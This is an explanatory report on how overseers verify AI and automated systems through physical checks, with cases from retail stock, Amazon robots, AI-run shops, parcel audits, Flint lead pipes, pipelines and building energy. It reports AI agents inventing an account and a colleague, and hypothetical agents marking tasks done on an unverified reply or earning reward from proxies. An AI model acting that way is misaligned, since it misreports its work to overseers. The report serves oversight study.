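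| Signature | Somebody accepted the parcel | Wrong item, damage found on opening, a signature from the wrong person |
| Stock record | The total of all recorded arrivals, sales and corrections | Theft, breakage, misplaced items, scanning errors |

All of these signals describe a particular moment, so the company has to decide when a delivery counts as complete. If it pays a contractor to leave parcels at the right door, the contractor has done the job even if a parcel is stolen an hour later. If the required outcome is that the customer receives the goods, the theft means the delivery failed, which a photograph taken at the door can't show.

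### How far stock records depart from the shelves

In *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, DeHoratius and Raman (2008) examined nearly 370,000 stock records from 37 stores of one retailer and found 65% of them inaccurate. They counted a record as inaccurate if it differed at all from the quantity in the store, so many of the errors were small. Kang and Gershwin (2004), citing earlier work on what appears to be the same data, report that 20% of the records were off by six or more items.

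Some errors start before the goods reach a store. Supply Chain Management Review describes an electronics retailer where 25% of product records were wrong before a new store opened, probably because of mistakes at the distribution centre.

A wrong record can also prevent its own correction. Suppose a shop's computer reorders a product when its recorded stock falls to five, but the record shows eight when the shelf is empty. Nobody can buy the product, so the record stays at eight and the computer never reorders. An AI system rewarded for the share of products recorded as in stock would get full credit for this product.

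Newer evidence suggests that such errors are costly. Rekik, Rogelio and colleagues (2026), in *Inventory record inaccuracy in grocery retailing*, studied 24,000 products in 11 grocery stores. Counting the stock raised sales by 11% across a store, and the whole gain came from products whose records had overstated the stock. The study was a quasi-experiment, without full random assignment, so the size of the gain is less certain than in a randomised trial. But the pattern makes sense, because overstated records stop stores from reordering products that have run low.

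### Counting a part at a time

In *cycle counting*, staff recount part of the stock on a schedule, so they never have to close the building to count everything. They usually count valuable or fast-moving goods more often. Suppose a warehouse holds 10,000 products. Staff might count the 1,000 most important monthly, the next 2,000 quarterly and the other 7,000 once a year. That makes 27,000 product counts a year, compared with 120,000 if they counted everything monthly.

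Product traits other than value and speed of sale are also useful guides to what to count. DeHoratius and Raman found that 26.4% of the variation in record errors lay between product categories and 2.7% between stores, so choosing the right products matters more than choosing the right stores. Rekik and colleagues found larger errors in perishable goods and in products that staff restocked often, and counting perishables brought larger benefits.

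Sales data can also help decide which products to count. If a product sells twice a day on average and customers buy it independently, the chance of three days without a sale is about 0.25%. If that happens while the record still shows stock, somebody should check the shelf. The warehouse still needs a small random sample to estimate its overall error rate. Counters should not see the recorded quantity before they count, because it is easy to copy.

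Cameras could make counting cheaper still. In September 2025, Starbucks announced an app that counted milk, syrups and other supplies using tablet cameras. *Why the Starbucks AI inventory tool failed at full scale* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the app had reached 11,300 stores before the company withdrew it in May 2026. The vendor, NomadGo, had advertised 99% accuracy, according to the Miami Herald. Even if that meant 99% of product counts were right, a store counting 100 products would have a 63% chance of at least one error each time.

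Cunningham reported for Reuters that the app often confused similar types of milk or missed items. In *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment* (Rogelberg, 2026), a shift supervisor said that the store received too little of a product when the app overcounted it, and that the app became less accurate over time. These are employees' accounts. Starbucks passed on comments from other baristas who said the app had improved stock-taking, and no published error rate resolves the disagreement.

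A company can get such a rate by first comparing the new method with physical counts in a few stores. *RFID-Enabled Visibility and Retail Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (2021) describes a field test of this kind for radio tags. The test used daily physical counts of every product in one category for 23 weeks, in eight stores where the tags corrected the records and five where they did not.

### How Amazon labelled a robot's successes

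Amazon's robot pushes items into crowded fabric bins, which have elastic bands across the front to stop things falling out. Hudson and colleagues analysed 100,000 attempts, and human observers checked the outcome of each. The robot succeeded in 85.86% of them. In another 9.31% it failed to insert the item but kept hold of it, so it could try again later. The other 4.83% were defects: 3,767 cases in which something fell to the floor, 244 of damage and 819 of other problems.

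Item tracking had already labelled the drops and failed insertions automatically. If the company had relied on tracking alone, and tracking had made no mistakes, the measured success rate would have been 86.9%. The difference is only about one percentage point, but over 14 billion placements it would come to roughly 150 million items.

Some of the "other" problems, such as an item sticking out of its bin or a band not closing properly, could make the item fall later, when a mobile robot carries the shelves away. The observers recorded the state of the bin after each attempt, so their success rate does not show how many items were still in the right place when somebody needed them. A warehouse can measure this with little extra work by linking each placement to the next attempt to pick the item, since the picker has to look in the bin anyway. However, a missing item may have been lost at any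 point since the robot put it there.

The robot's planning software also shows how a convenient measure can leave out the consequences of failure. It chooses placements to maximise the expected number of items stored per hour, so a failure matters only through the time it takes. For placements into free space, failed attempts took an average of 10.2 seconds when they ended in a defect and 18.2 seconds when the robot safely kept the item. By this measure, dropping an item is better than keeping it after a failed attempt, even though a person has to pick up the dropped item. A version that learned to predict success and timing raised the storage rate by about 7%, but the published comparison does not include defect rates. Hudson and colleagues acknowledge that some failures are worse than others and that expanding the system will require much more work on defects.

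### Shops run by AI agents

An AI agent that manages a shop works mainly from messages and records, and people handle the goods. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had a Claude model called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Andon Labs opened two larger businesses in 2026. A Claude agent called Luna manages one, a gift shop in San Francisco. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes the other, a Stockholm café run by an agent called Mona.

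Several of the agents' mistakes appear in three sources: Anthropic's account of the first shop; Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which quotes reporters who visited Luna's shop; and Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026), which quotes Andon Labs.

| Agent | What it stated or assumed | What was true | Who found out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claudius | Customers could pay into a certain account | It had invented the account | Not reported | Anthropic |
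| Claudius | It had discussed restocking with Sarah at Andon Labs | No such person existed | An Andon Labs employee | Anthropic |
| Claudius | It would deliver goods in person | It was a language model without a body | Anthropic employees | Anthropic |
| Luna | A photograph showed a loose coaster on the floor | It was a built-in electrical cover | A shop assistant | Slashdot |
| Mona | The café could use 120 eggs | It had no stove | Café staff | Willison |

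Most of the corrections came from people who were there or knew the facts. A second AI agent was less useful. In the second phase of the office experiment (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025), an AI "CEO" supervised Claudius and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that the two agents used the same underlying model and shared many blind spots.

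Stock could also disappear without the agent noticing. Claudius learned of possible thefts from the fridge only because an employee reported seeing people take items without paying. An agent that asks for a physical check may also not get one. When Luna tells the assistant to check something in the back of the shop, the assistant sometimes ignores the request to avoid leaving the sales floor unattended.

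Other mistakes could be caught without a physical check. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a café with a handful of employees. Andon Labs suggested to reporters that Mona loses access to earlier orders once they no longer fit in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. A list of past orders that the agent must consult before buying would address this. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports a different kind of problem, in which Mona arranged a 5 a.m. delivery although the driver had no code or key and nowhere to leave the boxes. Mona would have needed somebody who knew the building to tell it about these access limits.

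A shop's balance gives its owner one easy and fairly reliable measure of the outcome. Luna's initial $100,000 had fallen to $60,000 by September 2026. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days in November. But a falling balance does not show whether the cause is bad stock control, high rent or a lack of customers.

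Better tools and newer models helped. In the second phase, Claudius could always see what it had paid for its stock, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare. People still delivered the goods and filled the shelves. The reported mistakes are anecdotes, some chosen because they are funny, and nobody has published the agents' overall error rate.

### An audit plan for 50,000 parcels a day

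Suppose a company delivers 50,000 parcels a day and 1.7% of deliveries fail in one of five ways. All rates and prices here are assumed. The company can combine three checks:

- A model examines a photograph of every delivery, at one cent each. It detects 60% of wrong addresses and 70% of visibly crushed boxes. It also wrongly flags 1% of sound deliveries, and staff follow up every flag with a $2 call.
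- Staff contact the recipients of 1,000 randomly chosen parcels two days after delivery, at $2 each. For now, assume that everyone answers and reports accurately.
- Inspectors visit 50 random addresses just after delivery and open the parcel with the recipient, at $40 each.

| Failure | Number per day | Found by photographs | Found by recipient confirmation | Found by inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
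| Wrong address | 200 | 120 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Visibly crushed box | 100 | 70 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Damage inside an intact box | 150 | 0 | 3 | 0.15 |
| Wrong item | 250 | 0 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Theft after delivery | 150 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 850 | 190 | 17 | 0.7 |
| Daily cost | | $1,860 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Cost per failure found | | $10 | $118 | $2,857 |

Photographs cost the least per failure found, but they would never reveal a wrong item, the most common failure. Checking by photograph alone would give an estimated failure rate of 0.38%, less than a quarter of the true rate. An AI system rewarded for photographs that show no failure would receive the same reward whether or not it packed the right goods.

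Recipient confirmation covers all five failures. One day's calls estimate the failure rate to within about 0.8 percentage points, and 30 days' calls to within about 0.15. The company can also use the calls to correct the verdicts based on photographs, as in prediction-powered inference. But the estimate depends on who answers. If all 17 people with a problem reply but only 60% of the others do, the apparent failure rate is 2.8% instead of 1.7%. Staff therefore need to keep trying to reach people who don't reply, and the $2 price has to cover those attempts.

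Inspections help to explain what recipients report, though they are a poor way to find individual failures. A recipient whose parcel is missing usually can't tell whether the driver left it elsewhere or somebody stole it. An inspector who arrives just after the driver can, because a misdelivered parcel is already missing and a parcel that will be stolen later is probably still there. In 30 days, the inspectors would expect to find about six misdelivered parcels among 1,500. The count could easily be three or ten by chance, so the company would need several months of visits to get a good estimate of how many losses are due to each cause.

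The whole plan costs $5,860 a day, or about 12 cents per parcel, compared with $100,000 for contacting every recipient and $2 million for inspecting every parcel. Suppose the calls reveal that one packing fault causes half of the wrong items, and each wrong item costs $30 to put right. Correcting the fault would save $3,750 a day, nearly the combined cost of the random calls and inspections. The company could then make fewer calls, but it should still make enough to notice if the fault returns.

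## Worked case: pipes, energy systems and other infrastructure

In infrastructure, a single physical check can require an excavation, a shutdown or a year of metering. Missing a failure can also be dangerous, since a lead pipe can poison a child and a gas pipeline can rupture. Operators therefore use predictions to decide where to check. They find more failures for the money this way, but they learn little about the places predicted to be safe.

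### The search for lead pipes in Flint

In April 2014, Flint, Michigan, began drawing its drinking water from the Flint River without the treatment that keeps pipes from corroding. Lead leached into the water from the *service lines*, the pipes that connect homes to the water main. In 2016 the city began using public money to replace as many lead or galvanised steel lines as it could afford, but it did not know where they were.

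Flint's records of its water service lines were more than 100,000 handwritten index cards and a set of annotated maps. In *ActiveRemediation*, Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues (2018) compared these records with pipes that somebody had seen. About a quarter of the 1,489 lines recorded as copper contained lead or galvanised steel, and 24 of the 84 recorded simply as lead were copper throughout.

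Digging up a line cost $2,500 if it turned out to be copper and $5,000 if the crew had to replace it. A hydrovac truck, which loosens soil with a water jet and sucks it away, could expose a small part of the line for as little as $250. But it could not dig through pavement, so 20% to 25% of attempts failed.

A hydrovac inspection costs $250 and saves a $2,500 excavation whenever the line is copper. If *p* is the chance that a line is dangerous, inspecting first is worthwhile when (1 − *p*) × $2,500 is more than $250, which means when *p* is below 90%. If failed inspections cost the same as successful ones, the threshold drops to about 87%. In an example with 1,000 homes, 77% of them with dangerous lines, Abernethy and colleagues calculate that inspecting every home first would cost $5,325 per line replaced, compared with $5,747 for excavating straight away.

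The first digs were misleading because officials had chosen homes where they expected to find lead. In the pilot, 33 of 36 homes had dangerous lines, and in the next phase 165 of 171 excavations found lead. Most of these homes were in three neighbourhoods. In November 2016 the researchers estimated that the city needed between 20,600 and 37,100 replacements. Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019) reports that such early estimates proved too high. The lines replaced by late 2018, plus those that Eric Schwartz, one of the researchers, believed were still in the ground, total roughly 12,800 to 13,900. The unrepresentative digs probably contributed to the overestimate, though the earlier range also depended on how many of Flint's empty homes were counted.

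The researchers therefore persuaded the city to use hydrovac inspections to learn about other neighbourhoods. They chose some homes to represent the whole city and others because they were of special interest. Their model estimated each home's risk mainly from its age, value and location. A second stage pulled the estimates for precincts with few inspections towards the city average. They fed each new result back into the model.

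*ActiveRemediation* also proposes a more systematic method, with separate rules for inspection and replacement. Replacement crews go to the homes with the highest estimated risk. Hydrovac crews inspect homes drawn at random, with a higher chance of selection for homes whose risk estimates are uncertain, often those near 70%. Inspecting a home at 70% has a fair chance of preventing a wasted excavation and also improves the estimates for similar homes, whereas inspecting one at 99% would rarely change the decision to dig.

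On 1,606 homes kept out of its training data, the model was right 91.6% of the time. It missed 3% of dangerous lines and wrongly flagged 27% of safe ones. The paper labels these two error rates inconsistently, but this is the only reading that fits its other figures. About 77% of the homes in the data had dangerous lines, so the model may be less accurate in districts where lead is rare.

The researchers then simulated their method on the homes the city had already checked. In the simulation, crews found a safe line on only 2% of replacement visits, compared with 18.8% in reality, and the cost per line replaced fell by 10.7%. The 98% success rate sometimes associated with the model comes from this simulation. The real rate for replacement visits up to September 2017 was 81.2%, and Abernethy and colleagues note that their model had less influence on those visits than on the hydrovac inspections.

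### What happened without the model

In 2018 the engineering firm AECOM took over the programme and stopped using the model's predictions. The mayor, Karen Weaver, wanted crews to work in every ward and, later, at every house on the chosen blocks, because residents were asking why they had dug up a neighbour's pipe and left theirs. The table uses Route Fifty's figures.

| Period and area | Homes checked | Dangerous lines found | Hit rate |
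|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2017, with the model | 8,833 | 6,228 | 70.5% |
| 2018 to mid-December, without it | 10,531 | 1,567 | 14.9% |
| Fifth Ward, January to August 2018 | 163 | 156 | 95.7% |
| Second Ward, January to August 2018 | 1,220 | 46 | 3.8% |

The fall from 70.5% to 14.9% overstates the model's contribution. Earlier crews had started in the areas with the most lead, so fewer dangerous lines remained, and the city had deliberately stopped concentrating on homes likely to have them. But the ward figures show that lead was still easy to find. The model predicted that about 80% of digs in the Fifth Ward would find lead, and AECOM dug less there than in any other ward.

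The digs in the Second Ward still had some value because they found 46 dangerous lines in an area that the model rated among the safest. Crews following the model would have reached those homes last, if at all. At $250 an inspection, each dangerous line cost about $6,600 to find. With full excavations, digging up the copper lines alone would have cost nearly $64,000 for each dangerous line found. A city could reasonably pay $6,600 to protect a family from lead and still send its crews to the Fifth Ward first.

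The hydrovac inspections also missed some lead, because the small holes exposed only part of the pipe. In mid-2018, crews found lead in lines that had appeared to be copper. Weaver switched to full excavation, which she called a "100 percent guarantee". The city could instead have fully excavated a random sample of the lines that had passed, to learn how often the cheaper method missed lead.

After the state threatened to suspend payments, the city started using the model again. BlueConduit's *MLive*, in which the model builders' own company summarizes a local news report, gives the hit rate as 70% again. According to Michigan Public (2019), Weaver still wanted crews to excavate and check every line in the city. Under that policy, the model determines which families wait longest, and crews eventually find the errors in its low-risk predictions.

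### Checking the pipes recorded as safe

Most cities will not dig up every service line, so they need another way to find lead that their records miss. The US Environmental Protection Agency's Lead and Copper Rule Improvements of October 2024 require water systems to inspect a random sample of the lines they have recorded as non-lead. The rule also requires them to replace nearly all lead lines, generally within ten years.

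According to an EPA fact sheet (2024), a utility first lists the non-lead lines that need validation. It leaves out lines that somebody has already seen at two points, lines that replaced lead or galvanised ones, and lines recorded as installed after lead pipes became illegal (June 1988 under the federal ban, earlier in some states and cities). The utility then draws its sample from the list. If the list has fewer than 1,500 lines, the sample must include at least 20% of them. For longer lists, the minimum rises from 322 to 384 lines.

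The last column of the table shows how many lead lines could remain on the list if the sample contained none, at 95% confidence.

| Lines on the list | Lines to inspect | Lead lines that a clean sample cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 12 (12%) |
| 1,000 | 200 | 13 (1.3%) |
| 10,000 | 371 | 78 (0.8%) |
| 100,000 | 384 | 775 (0.8%) |

Small towns therefore get a much weaker guarantee about the proportion of lead, and large cities could still have hundreds of lead lines.

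Inspectors must see the outside of each line at two or more points. Where the utility owns one part and the householder the other, they must see both parts. They can dig a small hole, look in a meter pit, or look at the pipe where it enters the building. At Flint's hydrovac price, 384 inspections would cost about $96,000, while at the prices DC Water gives for test pits, they would cost between $400,000 and $730,000. Two viewing points make inspectors less likely to miss a short piece of lead, but there could still be lead between them.

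If a householder refuses access, the utility picks another line at random. This keeps the sample at full size, but if lead is more common in homes that refuse, the results will understate how common it is overall. The sample also mixes lines that utilities classified by different methods. If a predictive model classified 5% of the lines on a large city's list, only about 19 of the 384 inspections would test the model's classifications, and finding no lead in those 19 would rule out only error rates above about 15%. A utility that relies on a model should inspect extra lines from among those the model classified.

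CDM Smith, an engineering consultancy that advises utilities on the rule, suspects that EPA added validation partly because of machine learning and other methods that classify a pipe without anyone seeing it. Each state decides whether to accept such predictions. If inspectors find lead, the utility must report the location and the method that had classified the line as safe. It should then determine whether the mistake was isolated or the method is unreliable. If the method is unreliable, the utility may have to reclassify other lines as unknown, but the fact sheet sets no error rate above which it must do so.

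Most utilities have until 31 December 2034 to finish the inspections. A state can waive the requirement for a utility that completes an equally strict study before November 2027. A utility could rely on a faulty model for years before it does its inspections.

The rule remains in force, but a trade body for utilities, the American Water Works Association, has challenged it in court. The federal appeals court in Washington heard the case on 30 September 2026. In *Challenges to the LCRI*, Kutzing and McProud, two CDM Smith consultants, expect a ruling around spring 2027 and report that the judges asked mainly whether having access to a pipe on private land means that a utility "controls" it. If the court decides that it does not, the requirement to inspect the householder's part of the line may also be in doubt. NRDC, an environmental group that is a party to the case, notes in *Groups Head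 to Court to Defend Lead Pipe Rule* (2026) that the Trump administration is also defending the rule. In August, EPA issued final guidance on finding and replacing lead pipes. Willson reports in *EPA finalizes lead pipe guidance over enviro objections* (2026) that critics fear the guidance offers utilities ways to delay the work.

### Verification digs on oil and gas pipelines

Operators can inspect a buried oil or gas pipeline by sending a tool through it. The tool takes magnetic or ultrasonic readings of the pipe wall, and analysts turn them into a list of probable defects with estimated depths. This list is a proxy for the pipe's condition, and to test it, the operator digs up the pipe at some of the listed defects and measures them directly. ROSEN Group, an inspection company, notes that a small number of excavated defects may have to represent thousands.

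Engineers compare predicted and measured depths on a *unity plot*, where perfect predictions fall along a diagonal line. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can delay a repair. Suppose the tool is specified to estimate 80% of depths within a stated tolerance. If its estimates for 16 of 20 excavated defects are within that tolerance, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 56% to 94%, so the tool may be meeting its specification or may be much worse. If only 10 of the 20 are within tolerance, the interval is 27% to 73%, and the tool has very probably failed to meet its specification.

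The industry standard for these inspections is the American Petroleum Institute's API 1163, *In-line Inspection Systems Qualification*, now in its third edition (2021). Irth, a pipeline software company, summarises the standard's three levels of validation. Level 1 is only for pipelines whose defects pose little risk, and requires no new field measurements. An operator can instead compare the tool's results with defects that crews measured and recoated in earlier excavations. Level 2 uses field measurements to test whether the tool met its specification, with intervals like the ones above. Level 3 uses them to estimate how well the tool performed on a particular run, as Oldfield explains in *Validation of ILI performance using in-field data*. US regulations make the standard binding, but Cuervo and McQueen note in *The Third Edition of API Standard 1163, In-line Inspection Systems Qualification*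 (2022) that the regulations had incorporated the second edition, from 2013.

Field measurements also have errors. If the tool is accurate to within 10% of the wall thickness and the field measurement to within 2%, their readings of the same defect should differ by no more than about √(10² + 2²), or 10.2%. If the field measurement is also accurate only to within 10%, the allowance grows to 14.1%, and a poor tool is more likely to pass. This arithmetic supports ROSEN Group's recommendation to use more precise field measurements for validation than for ordinary repairs, although the company sells these services.

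Digs can reveal a serious fault in an inspection tool that otherwise works. *Leveraging API 1163 Validation and Verification to Manage SCC*, a conference case study, describes ultrasonic inspections in two consecutive years of a pipeline prone to stress corrosion cracking (SCC). The digs supported the tool's ability to detect cracks but showed that it tended to underestimate their depth.

### The defects that the tool does not report

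An operator who digs only where a tool reports defects can find false alarms and wrong depths, but learns very little about the defects the tool missed. For example, two tools might inspect a pipeline with 1,000 real defects. The first reports 900 of them and the second only 450, and one in ten of each tool's reports is a false alarm. If the operator digs at 50 reported places for each tool, about 45 will have real defects both times, so the tools will look equally good even though the first missed 100 defects and the second missed 550.

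An excavation also exposes some of the pipe around the reported defect, so it occasionally reveals another defect that the tool missed. But these finds only show what the tool misses near the defects it reports.

Digging at random locations would give an unbiased estimate of how many defects the tool misses, but it would be very expensive. If the tool misses one defect per mile and each dig exposes ten metres of pipe, crews would need about 160 digs on average to find one. Random sampling is more practical for checking what a pipe is made of, because every dig provides material to check. Where pipeline records are incomplete, US operators can make one excavation per mile, or 150 for a group of similar pipes longer than 150 miles (Inspectioneering, 2024). They can also propose another plan that gives at least 95% confidence.

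A second tool that works on a different principle can help estimate how many defects the first one missed. Suppose the first tool reports 800 real defects, the second reports 600, and 480 appear on both lists. The first tool found 480 of the second's 600, or 80%. If it also found 80% of the defects that the second tool missed, there are 800/0.8, or 1,000, defects in all, and the first tool missed 200. The estimate will be too low if both tools tend to miss the same defects, such as very narrow cracks.

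The operator can also test the tool on known defects. If crews have measured 40 defects, recoated them and left them in place, the operator can count how many the tool reports on its next run. A pressure test with water can also reveal severe defects that no tool reported, because the pipe leaks or bursts there, but the operator has to shut down the line to run it.

### Energy that a building did not use

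An electricity meter can measure how much energy a building used under an AI controller, but not how much it would have used under the old one. The saving is the difference between the two. A building can run only one controller at a time, so the overseer has to estimate the second figure, however accurate the meter is.

One solution is a *baseline model*, which predicts energy use under the old controller from conditions such as the weather. *Validation of methods to estimate the uncertainty of buildings energy savings* (2026) describes a widely used protocol in which the building has, for example, a year of metering before the change and a year after it. The saving is

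Σ (*Ê*_d − *E*_d),

where *E*_d is the energy used on day *d* after the change and *Ê*_d is the baseline model's prediction for that day. Suppose a building used 1,000 megawatt-hours in the year before it got an AI controller and 950 in the year after. This looks like a 5% saving. But if the second year was mild and the model predicts that the old controller would have used only 930, the AI controller wasted 20.

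The prediction's uncertainty can easily exceed the saving. If a model is typically wrong by 10% on a single day and its daily errors are independent, they mostly cancel over a year and leave a margin of about 1%. In practice, errors on consecutive days are often in the same direction. If their correlation is 0.7, a year contains only as much information as 64 independent days, and the margin grows to about 2.4%. It would then be impossible to confirm a real saving of 2% after two years of metering.

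Switching between the controllers gives a more direct comparison. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested an AI system from DeepMind and Google on the cooling plants of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. The AI and the ordinary controller, from the equipment company Trane, ran the plants on alternate days for three months, so each ran on every day of the week once a fortnight. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each switch to reduce carry-over from the previous controller. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand, and weighted the results by how often those conditions occurred.

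The AI used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, while staying within comfort and safety limits about as well as the ordinary controller. Trane's engineers had tuned the ordinary controller before the trial, so the savings do not include improvements that routine maintenance could have produced. But the trials ran in a season of changing weather, and the AI saved less when it was hot and demand was high, so a building in a hot climate might save less over a full year.

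Alternating between controllers also protects the comparison from slow changes in the equipment. The plants' temperature sensors drifted, and chillers lose efficiency as dirt and minerals build up inside them. Cleaning a chiller between the two periods of a before-and-after study could be mistaken for a saving, but in an alternating trial it helps both controllers. However, alternation can't be used to evaluate decisions whose effects last for weeks, such as the order in which the chillers take turns running, which the researchers left out of the trial. They also could not test which parts of their system had produced the savings, because each comparison would have needed its own long trial.

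In this case, rewards were easy to obtain, but the saving was hard to establish. The AI's reward was based on readings of the plant's metered energy use, which arrived every five minutes. Using less energy than before is a good training target as long as the comfort limits hold, but the reward alone could not show whether the AI was better than the controller it replaced.

*From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a more recent system whose baseline model is fitted only to days when the building's ordinary management system was in control. The developers compared 295 candidate models and ranked them by accuracy, consistency between periods and tendency to predict too much or too little. This was sensible, because choosing among so many models by the saving each implied could make almost any controller look good. The selected baseline assumes that cooling needs rise once the day's average temperature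 passes 20.25°C. The method still depends on the days with and without the AI being comparable. If operators switch the AI off whenever the building is hard to cool, the baseline will be fitted to unusual days.

### Why reported savings tend to be too high

Trials that rely on simulated baselines may exaggerate savings. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024) found an average saving of 26% among studies that controlled whole buildings but compared the results with simulations, and gives systematic overestimation as a possible explanation. *Why has advanced commercial HVAC control not yet achieved its promise?* (2024), which covers heating, ventilation and air conditioning, cites a survey of homes in which simulated baselines gave consistently higher savings than measured baselines. It recommends tuning the old controller before the comparison,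 as Trane did.

Testing an AI controller in only part of a building creates another error, because heat moves through walls. Suppose an AI lets one office get slightly warmer and cuts its cooling energy from 100 units to 80. Heat then flows into the offices next door, whose cooling systems use 15 more units. The office's meter shows a saving of 20 units, but the building has saved only 5. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) warns that such errors can be large and proposes a correction based on temperature readings from the neighbouring rooms.

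*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reviewed 28 studies of AI control and found that only five had evidence from real infrastructure. Reported savings on cooling ranged from about 7% to 27%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the DeepMind and Trane work as evidence for AI control of commercial cooling, but describes it as two field experiments rather than a lasting, widespread rollout.

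### Comparing the three cases

The costs of an alternating trial are metering, analysis and the savings lost while the old controller is running. If a plant spends $1 million a year on electricity, spread evenly, and the AI would save 10%, running the old controller on half the days for three months loses $12,500 in savings.

| Case | Price of a check | Delay | Are the failures that matter in the sample? |
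|---|---|---|---|
| Lead service lines | $250 for a hydrovac inspection, $2,500 for an excavation that finds copper | None once the pipe is visible | Only if crews also check homes that the model rates as safe |
| Pipeline defects | An excavation and a precise measurement for each defect | Until a crew can excavate after the tool's run | False alarms and wrong depths are, but missed defects mostly are not |
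| Energy savings | Metering, plus about $12,500 of lost savings in the example | Three months for an alternating trial, about two years for a before-and-after study | Only if the trial covers hot weather and the meters cover neighbouring rooms |

More of the same checks would not fill these gaps. Digging at ten times as many reported defects would still reveal almost none of the missed ones, and reading an office's meter every second would not show the extra energy used next door. An operator with money for more checks should spend some of it on the homes, sections of pipe or seasons that the current sample leaves out, even though most of those checks will find nothing wrong.

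## Noticing that a proxy has replaced the outcome, and choosing what to do

An overseer can start with sound physical checks and, a year later, have a success rate based almost entirely on proxies. This change usually comes from small choices about databases, budgets and reports rather than a deliberate decision, and those choices leave traces in the records.

### How the replacement happens

The simplest cause is a default setting. If a database records a pass unless someone ticks "failed", every unchecked case counts as a pass. Suppose a utility makes 1,000 repairs, inspects 100 at random and finds eight failures. The inspected repairs succeeded 92% of the time, but the database shows 992 passes, or 99.2%. If the utility halves its inspections, it will find about four failures and the recorded rate will rise to 99.6%. A success rate that improves when inspections fall is a strong sign of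 this fault. So is a large number of passes with no inspector or inspection date.

Audits can also shrink relative to the work without anyone cutting them. The sign is a number of checks that stays constant while the work grows. Suppose a delivery company pays for 500 checks a month while its monthly deliveries grow from 5,000 to 100,000. The audit budget hasn't changed, but the audit rate has fallen from 10% to 0.5%. The company can still estimate its overall failure rate about as precisely as before. But to deter a false report, the driver's loss if caught must now be 199 times the gain from going undetected, up from nine times. And a new depot with 1% of the deliveries gets only about five checks a month.

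People often mistake a simulator's score for a measured result after somebody shortens its label. Suppose a protein team's spreadsheet lists 60 "predicted binders" among 100 designs, and a manager copies the figure onto a slide as "60 binders". The slide is dated Monday, but the team sent the designs to the laboratory the Friday before, and the assay takes three weeks. Dates like these are good evidence that a figure is a prediction, because the assay could not have finished. Another sign is that the figure has no sample numbers or raw instrument files behind it.

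Sometimes the only evidence is the system's own report. Suppose an AI agent asks a shop assistant to restock a shelf, gets the reply "OK" and marks the shelf as restocked. In the records, the same account opens and closes the task, often within seconds, and almost never reports a failure. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, gives the real example of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent from 2023. Its developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct from flawed outcomes when it graded its own work. Of the nine systems in the survey that run the whole research loop by themselves, only one had outside validation of its results within the loop, and it predates agents built on language models.

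An outcome that takes a long time to measure can easily be dropped from a dashboard. Suppose a utility counts a repair as sound if the joint is still dry after 12 months. Its monthly dashboard never has results for repairs made in the past year, so an analyst replaces the measure with "dry on the day of repair". The success rate jumps from 90% to 98%, although the crews work as before. The records show a new definition, a jump on the date it took effect, and no later readings of the old measure.

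An overseer who inherits a system can look for all of these faults by drawing 50 reported successes at random and asking for the physical measurement behind each. If the staff can produce only two, physical checks probably support no more than about 14% of all reported successes. This takes a day or two of office work and requires no excavation.

### Keeping a record of the evidence

The best protection is to record what kind of evidence supports each result. The entry should also give the date, the instrument or person that supplied the evidence, and the version of the AI system. For a physical check, it should say whether the case came from a random draw, a complaint or a high risk score, so that nobody mistakes the failure rate among complaints for the overall rate. The overseer should add new evidence without overwriting the old entry. If a sensor passed a joint and an excavation later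 found a leak, the overseer needs both results to count the false pass.

The table shows what such a record might contain for a month of 10,000 pipe repairs. The figures are hypothetical.

| Best evidence for the repair | Repairs | Recorded as sound |
|---|---|---|
| Physical check of a random sample | 300 | 279 (93%) |
| Pressure sensor | 6,200 | 6,014 (97%) |
| The system's own report | 2,500 | 2,475 (99%) |
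| None | 1,000 | Unknown |

The utility should report that 93% of randomly checked repairs were sound, with a margin of error of about 2.9 percentage points, and that it physically checked 3% of all repairs. If it merged these rows and counted repairs with unknown outcomes as passes, it would report a success rate of 97.7%. It can also publish the sensor figure if it describes it as the share of repairs that passed a pressure reading.

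"Unknown" has to remain a separate category, because leaving those cases out also changes the result. Suppose a company tries to contact the recipients of 1,000 parcels. It confirms 900 good deliveries and 20 failures, and cannot reach the other 80 recipients. The true success rate is between 90% and 98%. Counting the unknown cases as passes gives 98%, and leaving them out gives 97.8%, so both methods put the estimate at or near the top of the range.

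These records take work, but reconstructing the evidence later takes more. A repair crew can photograph and measure a joint in minutes while the trench is open, but anyone who wants the same facts a month later has to dig. According to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026), the author of a scientific paper structures an argument once, whereas everyone who checks an unstructured one must reconstruct it again. Good records are also possible in highly automated work. Ding and colleagues describe the Robot Scientist, a laboratory system that was testing hypotheses about yeast genes two decades ago and logged each hypothesis and its origins in machine-readable form. Modern systems often keep or publish less. Of the 24 working systems that the survey examined, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or activity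 logs needed to reproduce a run.

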